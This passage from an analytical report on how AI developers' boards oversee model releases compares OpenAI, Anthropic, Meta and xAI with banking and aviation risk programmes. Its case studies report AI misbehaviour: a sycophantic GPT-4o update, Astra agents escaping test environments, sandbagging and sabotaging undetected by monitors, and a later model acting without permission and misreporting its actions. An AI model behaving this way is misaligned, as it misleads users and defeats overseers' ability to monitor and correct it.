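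Christiano helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings while working at OpenAI, and later worked on AI for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by results that outsiders can verify. With him and Kolter, the committee has two members who can question a capability test on its technical merits, which very few boards could do.

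The separation is still thin. According to the *Report Card*, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They include two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) describes a possible stock market debut in 2027. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in the duties they owe to each, some of it from the company's chief compliance officer. The training may help, but nine people who have approved a launch plan as company directors seem unlikely to forbid it as foundation directors.

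A majority of OpenAI's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which directors qualify. The *Report Card* objects that Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

The *Report Card* is less reliable on the committee's staff. It claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum has no such clause. A broader clause, which may be more useful, requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to get a few testers of its own, and would then depend much less on what management chose to show it.

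### The people who do the testing

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the staff the committee relies on. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing a report in Wired, added that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace Heidecke.

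Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in launch decisions. That is reasonable, since a tester who joins a project at the start will understand the model better than one who receives it a week before launch. But the safety teams lose some independence, because the executive responsible for them is now also responsible for research. Separating the two roles is one way to satisfy the EU code, which OpenAI signed, though the code allows other arrangements and OpenAI may have assigned the monitoring to someone else.

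The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and a day later added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

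The two accounts mostly agree about who does what, with senior staff each responsible for a subject, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team had an overall view any longer, which is the issue that matters for a board. OpenAI says Jain has that view. If so, the directors are relying heavily on one person, who is two levels below the head of research in a reporting line that also produces the models.

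### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they took their case to the groups that oversee safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Balesni was also trying to get companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The letter said he had done this in discussion with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive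 message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It referred to a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in their letter, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, in an account carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected the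 three of leaking information about its secret model designs to an outside safety researcher. It also reported that OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He believes the company dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

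Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and its security staff can fairly ask about disappearing messages, although these are also an ordinary setting on a popular app. Whoever is right, the committee has a problem, because some of its information comes from employees who are willing to be difficult. It could read the investigation file and interview the safety staff itself, without managers in the room.

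On November 16 OpenAI began having Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these evaluations as independent. They partly meet the letter's first request. After an earlier pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, so it matters a good deal whether the assessors can give the committee their unredacted findings.

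### Anthropic's two executives and its trust

At Anthropic, two executives decide whether to release a model, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors who oversee them.

Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, staff assessed whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision and informed the board and the trust. The officer also reviewed major deployment contracts for consistency with the policy, and had to notify the board promptly of any breach that carried a serious risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is also Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, so he is hardly an independent check. But he shared in the decision under the policy, whereas OpenAI's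 Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Version 3 centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops the earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An executive who wants to pause can therefore no longer rely on the pledge, and would also have to persuade others that Anthropic has such a lead.

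Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the number it elects was to rise in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees can't veto a launch. They can choose directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but that takes months, so the trust is better suited to correcting a gradual change in the company's direction than to stopping a release due next week. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

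Anthropic also gave staff from METR, an outside organization, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems under a deal in the autumn of 2026, according to the Journal. Anthropic's employees may not share some categories of information with them, including model architectures, because the company considers the risk of a leak too high.

### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's comparison found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Only xAI's framework had no conditions for halting development. It also lacked commitments on how often to test and on making sure tests bring out everything a model can do. xAI said it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which commits it to very little.

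Someone must decide whether a model has met a condition for stopping its launch. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils did this, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. These councils are part of management, while Alphabet's directors oversee risk mainly through their audit and compliance committee. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team made the decision and could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta also committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

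One or two shareholders control the votes that elect the board at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, holds about 60% of its votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Meta's directors could vote to delay a model, but Zuckerberg could then replace them. For the same reason, they cannot realistically dismiss him as chief executive.

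Control can also work in favour of caution. Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a launch even if every investor objected, which is more freedom than Altman has. But nobody inside either man's company can force him to cancel one.

A stock market listing does not guarantee independent board oversight of safety. US exchanges require a listed company to have an independent audit committee with a written charter, but not a safety committee. They also exempt a company from needing a majority of independent directors if one person or group holds most of the votes.

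| Developer | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What reaches the directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff; Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board, which can halt a release | Safety decisions go to the committee; its chair also receives the company board's papers |
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2, replaced in February 2026) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust only by changing directors | Decisions on thresholds and safeguards; notice of serious breaches |
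| Google (2025 framework) | Google DeepMind's staff | Internal councils | Senior management and Alphabet's board, whose members Page and Brin can outvote other shareholders to elect | Risk reports, mainly through the audit and compliance committee |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Zuckerberg, as chief executive and controlling shareholder | Risk reports, mainly through the audit and risk oversight committee |
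| xAI (2025 framework) | xAI's staff | Management | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | At least the quarterly employee reports that California's SB 53 requires |

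## What happened when risky products reached users?

Directors can use a right to halt a release only if they know the release is coming. In the five cases below, from ChatGPT in 2022 to GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, managers or their staff made almost every decision that outsiders can trace. The earliest case is the only one where the public knows a fair amount about what directors heard, mainly because former directors later talked about it.

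### ChatGPT and the test in India

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and called it a research preview. Developers had been using close relatives of its model through OpenAI's API for months. The new part was a free web page where anyone could type a question. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Management approved the launch of ChatGPT. Helen Toner has said that the directors found out from Twitter, and sworn testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, partly supports her account. Zilis testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication".

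Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Mint's *Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyers accused her of passing him information, which she denied. But her account matches that of Toner, who has no such tie. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, not this launch.

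Sam Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection and that he had talked to the board about release plans. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied that an outside review had found that product safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal. Neither man identified an occasion when anyone had told the directors about ChatGPT. Managers can reasonably say in their defence that they expected a minor launch. A rule requiring board review only for more capable models would not have covered ChatGPT either.

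The test in India was a clearer breach because a rule existed. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a group of staff that was supposed to review important models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without that review. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey writes that the independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that the joint group had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

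Microsoft at first told the New York Times that the Indian test had not used GPT-4. It later confirmed that the test had used an early version, and that the joint group had not reviewed it beforehand.

In a deposition for the Musk trial, Mira Murati described a similar episode from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a competing company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, so it is hard to dismiss her as a longtime opponent of his.

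These episodes added to the directors' distrust of Altman, which led to his brief dismissal. The more lasting change came in September 2024, when OpenAI said its leadership would brief the new Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations "for major model releases". That commitment would probably have covered GPT-4, but it might not have covered a research preview built on an existing model.

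### The update that flattered people

The word "major" mattered again in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Within a day or two, users were posting screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication.

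*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually frank account of the episode, explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model did well on standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, so they had only their impression to set against the favourable results. The company launched the update and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

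OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery. But The New York Times reported in a November 2025 investigation that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had noticed the problem and set up a chat channel to discuss it. It also reported that users in the trial were more likely to come back each day. If that is right, managers had a correct warning but gave more weight to the usage figures.

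OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. It edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, in four days, because it was in the company's own app.

OpenAI has not named the person who approved the launch or said whether the board heard about it. The committee could have delayed the update, but management had no obvious reason to mention a change it considered minor. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because flattery is not one of the catastrophic risks it tracks. OpenAI's promises afterwards did not mention the board. The company said it would test for flattery, announce even small updates, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good. The last promise is the most valuable, because it gives weight to testers who can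 tell that something is wrong before they can measure it.

### Meta's rules on children

Nobody at OpenAI had set out to make a flatterer. At Meta, the behaviour that caused the scandal was in a rulebook.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of internal guidance for the staff and contractors who trained Meta's chatbots. The guidance allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

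Meta had already been warned publicly. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its reporters had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual role-play while using accounts registered to minors, and that employees had raised concerns internally. Meta called the Journal's tests contrived but tightened some controls. The passages about children stayed in the rulebook until Reuters asked about them. A spokesman then said they were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that Meta had removed them. That description is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the document.

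Later evidence points to the involvement of more senior people. In January 2026 Reuters described internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. Child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbot companions involving minors, and employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for turning the chatbots off. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. What Meta's directors knew about the rulebook or the argument over parental controls is not public.

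After the Reuters report, a senator opened an inquiry, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other firms to explain how they check that companion chatbots are safe for children. Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Its staff had apparently asked for such controls two years earlier.

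### Grok's prompts and pictures

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. Anything that goes wrong with it goes wrong in front of a large audience.

Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised a further check on prompt changes, round-the-clock monitoring, and publication of the prompts. It had also blamed an employee for an edit in February that told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

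In July xAI instructed Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours and were separate from the underlying model. That was probably true, so even a thorough safety test of the model alone would not have caught the problem. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9.

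In August 2025 xAI gave Grok, its chatbot, an image generator with a "spicy" mode. In late December people on X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CNN reported, from an unnamed source, that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on the image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks.

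xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. About a week later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tried it themselves, and Grok still complied with most of their requests. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot for a time. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January 2026, and California also ordered xAI to stop producing the illegal images.

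xAI has not said who approved the July instructions or the image feature, and nothing public shows what its directors heard about either. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in four days, while xAI took more than two weeks to announce a ban on undressing real people. Distribution was no excuse, because the same company owned the chatbot and the network that carried the pictures.

### Astra, released and withheld

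OpenAI knew far more about GPT-6 Astra before release than anyone had known about ChatGPT. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was extending its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, although OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

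By September 1 the doubt was gone, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws. In another, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, which it now considered good enough. For example, when tested with requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

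OpenAI released Astra two days later and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI qualified these results by saying that Astra had been following instructions to evade and was generally less likely than its predecessor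 to break safety rules. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this on launch day.

Later in September, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the result does not describe what customers received. But it complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra itself was better at staying within its authorised scope.

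In its two September posts, OpenAI did not name the person or body that approved the release. Under the company's rules, its leadership makes release decisions and the committee oversees them, so management almost certainly made this one. The committee evidently did not stop the release. No public record shows whether it voted, what it read, or whether it had asked for any of the August delays.

The committee has used its power before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, refused to say so when Fortune (2025) reported on the committee in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, but he had to answer as a witness in the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee had often caused other delays by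 asking for more data, and that it had met no pushback. Because he testified in May, neither formal request can have been about the August findings. His testimony is still the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI developer can slow a launch, but its usefulness is limited because nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

Not For Private Gain also found that the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for Critical models, which should have worried the committee. OpenAI had left them out because it said it would update the document before a model reached that level, but it had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. The company was therefore working out the safeguards and judging whether they were sufficient in the same few weeks, and the directors had no earlier written standard to hold it to. The coalition adds that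 the narrower framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. If that reading is correct, OpenAI slowed Astra under a promise that California could not have enforced through SB 53.

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on September 28 that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that a developer has to trade a model's persistence against its willingness to stay within limits (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety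 worries*). It seems reasonable to hold back a persistent agent that misreports its own actions.

Jain spoke for the company, and press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI without mentioning the committee. From the available evidence, management appears to have made this decision too, though the committee may have pressed for it without anyone saying so. The decision also applied only to release. Jain said that the company wanted its models to be safe internally as well. But in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, she applied the phrase "extremely high bar" only to what the company ships to users, even though the Hugging Face attack had begun in an internal test.

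### Information, authority and incentive

OpenAI's directors controlled the company and could have told management to delay ChatGPT's launch, but they did not know about it in advance. Requiring management to notify the board would have been an easy remedy, provided that the requirement also covered releasing existing models through new channels.

In India and in Grok's first two prompt incidents, reviewers existed but had too little authority. Someone launched a test or edited a prompt without asking them. Even perfect reports about either review process could have left directors wrong about whether it controlled what reached users. Kolter's committee has much stronger authority on paper and has used it, but management still decides which changes are major enough to bring to it.

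More information would have changed little at Meta. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist had read the rules on children and approved them. If the New Mexico documents give a fair picture, employees who objected to romantic chatbots lost the argument to a chief executive who wanted fewer restrictions. The case of Grok's images looks similar. In both companies the person with the strongest commercial interest in the product also had the final say, so the failure was one of authority as well as incentives. The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. OpenAI's account describes a missing test, which is a failure of information, but the New York Times reports that the company had enough information and was swayed by how often people came back.

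Incentives can also favour caution for a while. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic insisted that it had no need to, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Delay was costly for OpenAI then. By late September, its incentives had shifted towards caution. OpenAI had disclosed a string of incidents, Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace, and the company had added two other GPT-6 models to its range the week before, so it could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and still have something new to sell. Withholding the model was probably right, but it is weak evidence of what management would do with a similar model when nobody was watching and a rival was about to launch. The committee would then have to use its own power, which it could do only if someone had shown it the test results.

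## What do mandatory risk programmes in other sectors require, and do they work?

OpenAI's safety committee mostly sees the test results that management shows it. In banking and aviation, the law leaves management less choice by requiring companies to run a risk programme with written controls, a named officer responsible for them, independent tests, and reports to a regulator and usually to the board. Regulators have also imposed such programmes on individual companies that broke the law, including Facebook (now Meta).

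Mandatory risk programmes are fairly good at producing warnings. The companies that failed under them had usually received several, often from their own auditors, but had not accepted the cost or delay of a proper repair.

### Money laundering at TD Bank

A US bank must have a written programme for catching money laundering, and its board must approve it. The bank appoints a compliance officer, trains its staff and has its auditors or an outside firm test the controls. Software scans payments for suspicious patterns, analysts review what it flags, and the bank reports what they cannot explain to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Examiners can ask for almost any record. Wilfully failing to maintain a programme is itself a crime, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the bank meant to help a particular criminal.

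TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break these rules and to launder money. The Justice Department said TD's software failed to monitor about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, some $18 trillion, between 2018 and early 2024. The bank had left whole categories of payment out of the system, including most cheques, and had barely updated it for years. Managers kept spending flat even as profits and risks grew, a policy staff called the "flat cost paradigm". Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts.

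TD had every part of a programme on paper. The testing worked, in that internal auditors and regulators repeatedly told the bank that its monitoring was inadequate. But the compliance budget did not grow with the problem. Directors who asked how quickly analysts cleared their alerts would have learned nothing about the 92% that the software never scanned, because those payments produced no alerts. An AI developer that monitors only its own app would likewise get no alerts about how its models are used elsewhere.

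TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in total and to accept an outside monitor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion. The cap may well be the better penalty, because a bank under a cap keeps losing business until it fixes its programme, whereas it pays a fine only once.

FinCEN proposed new programme rules in April 2026. In its list of the main changes, FinCEN (2026) said that the existing rules set no standard for whether a programme is effective, and that it wanted banks to go beyond "mere technical compliance". Banks would also have to review the government's priorities when they assess their risks, according to a FinCEN (2026) fact sheet. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) said that enforcement against banks would focus on failures to carry out a programme rather than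 criticisms of its design.

The distinction sounds sensible but would have been hard to apply at TD. Leaving cheques out of the software was both a design decision and a large part of why the programme did not work. An examiner who is allowed to criticise a programme's design can point out a gap before criminals find it.

The proposal would also let "appropriate senior management" approve the written programme in place of the board. Little would be lost if directors were only approving it without scrutiny, but the change would remove the one occasion when each bank's directors are sure to have a chance to ask what the programme leaves out. The accounting firm BDO reports that public comment closed in June 2026 and that the Federal Reserve published its own version in July. The Fed's version omits a requirement in other bank regulators' joint proposal that a supervisor notify and consult FinCEN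 30 days before any significant action. FinCEN has also delayed until 2028 a rule that would require investment advisers to have similar programmes.

### Three lines, by regulation

The OCC has written a version of the Three Lines Model into its rules for large banks. OCC (2025) traces these "heightened standards" to a supervisory programme that the agency began in 2010, after the financial crisis, and turned into formal guidelines in 2014.

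Under the guidelines, the board approves the bank's arrangements for managing risk and a statement of how much risk the bank will take. Internal audit assesses the arrangements at least once a year. Directors must question management's recommendations and oppose them where necessary. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board, and the board or its risk committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay, so the chief executive cannot dismiss a risk officer for raising objections unless the board or committee agrees. OCC examiners work inside the largest banks and can check whether they comply. When a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan for fixing the problem, then issue a binding order and then impose fines.

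Wells Fargo was one of the first banks to come under the standards, but they did not stop its staff from opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Staff had been doing this since years before the standards, to meet sales targets they could not otherwise reach. The independent directors' investigation, published in 2017, found that the risk function had deferred to a powerful and very profitable retail division. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's size from 2018 until June 2025.

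In December 2025 the OCC proposed to apply the standards only to banks with more than $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. In *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), KPMG expected the number of covered banks to fall from 38 to 8. Mondaq put the fall at 31 to 5, presumably because it counted organisations, some of which own several banks. The OCC described the proposal as a change to the threshold, and would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky.

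TD would fall well below the new threshold, so the standards would not apply to it unless the OCC used that power. It was above the old threshold for most of the years in which its monitoring failed, so it broke the money-laundering rules while subject to both programmes. This could be evidence that the standards are not worth their cost or that banks of TD's size need watching, but a single case cannot show which.

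### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) tried to find out whether such controls work by studying just over 70 of the largest listed US bank groups. They used company filings to record whether each group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They combined these measures into an index.

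Groups that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and smaller losses on their shares' worst days during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The index mostly measures the standing of risk officers, which seems the right thing to measure, because a risk officer who earns a small fraction of what the head of trading earns will probably lose most arguments between them.

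This is still a correlation. Directors who dislike risk are likely both to pay a risk officer well and to lend cautiously, in which case the officer might add nothing. Measuring the score a year before the losses helps to rule out that banks strengthened risk management only after trouble, but it does not separate the effect of a strong risk officer from that of the cautious board that appointed one.

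*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) seems to conflict with this. Among 296 large financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. Erkens, Hung and Matos attribute this partly to independent boards raising more new capital at the time. Issuing shares at very low prices hurt existing shareholders but made the firms' lenders safer.

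So the two studies conflict less than they appear to. They measured different things, the influence of a bank's risk officer and the number of outside directors on its board, and a bank can have many outside directors and a risk officer with little influence. Erkens and his colleagues also measured success by returns to shareholders. For depositors, a board that raised expensive capital in 2008 may have done its job. A study of safety committees at AI developers would also have to choose which outcome to measure, and a developer's share price would be a poor guide to whether its chatbot harmed anyone.

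*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. The doubt about cautious boards applies here too. Still, this is about the best support a board could find for the idea that a head of safety should not report only to the person who wants to launch.

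### Boeing's safety management system

In aviation, a safety management system is a routine for finding operational hazards before they cause an accident. Staff report a problem, and the company estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, puts a control in place, and later checks that it works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to have these systems from 2015. In April 2024 it extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers, giving them several years to comply.

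Each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the budget and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety even when delegating tasks. This gives the executive more power than a bank's compliance officer, who can ask for a bigger budget but doesn't control it. The rule gives the board no particular task. FAA inspectors, who have access to the company's records, do most of the independent testing. The FAA can also impose civil penalties or act against the company's certificates, and there is no equivalent power for AI.

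Boeing had voluntarily adopted a system of this kind. After the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the shareholders' lawsuit, its board also set up an aerospace safety committee, and the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. By 2021, Boeing had most of the measures whose absence the court had noted.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without reinstalling four bolts. Nobody had made the record that company rules required, so nothing prompted an inspection. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that earlier attempts to fix the rules on removing parts had not worked.

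Before the accident, Congress had ordered the FAA to convene a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel read thousands of pages of company documents, interviewed more than 250 people and published its review the month after the accident. It found that Boeing's procedures followed the international model but were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees. Senior managers and other employees also had different views of the state of the safety culture. The panel worried that a manager who rated an employee's performance might also investigate that employee's safety complaint.

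A board committee that read every report Boeing's system produced would not have found the missing bolts, because the repair was not in the system. The unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt similarly bypassed xAI's review process. To find such gaps, a board needs someone to compare what the company released with what it reviewed.

Airlines have a more encouraging record. US carriers went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed large numbers of passengers. Safety management systems may well have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from the accident rate alone. Accidents had been getting rarer for decades, many airlines had adopted the systems before the rule required them, and aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same years.

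### What Facebook had to build

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not license social networks, so its programme for Facebook is the closest American precedent for an AI developer. An earlier, milder order, in force since 2012, required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy controls. PwC carried out the assessments and found the controls effective for a period that ended in early 2017. By then Facebook had known for over a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data taken from Facebook users without their consent.

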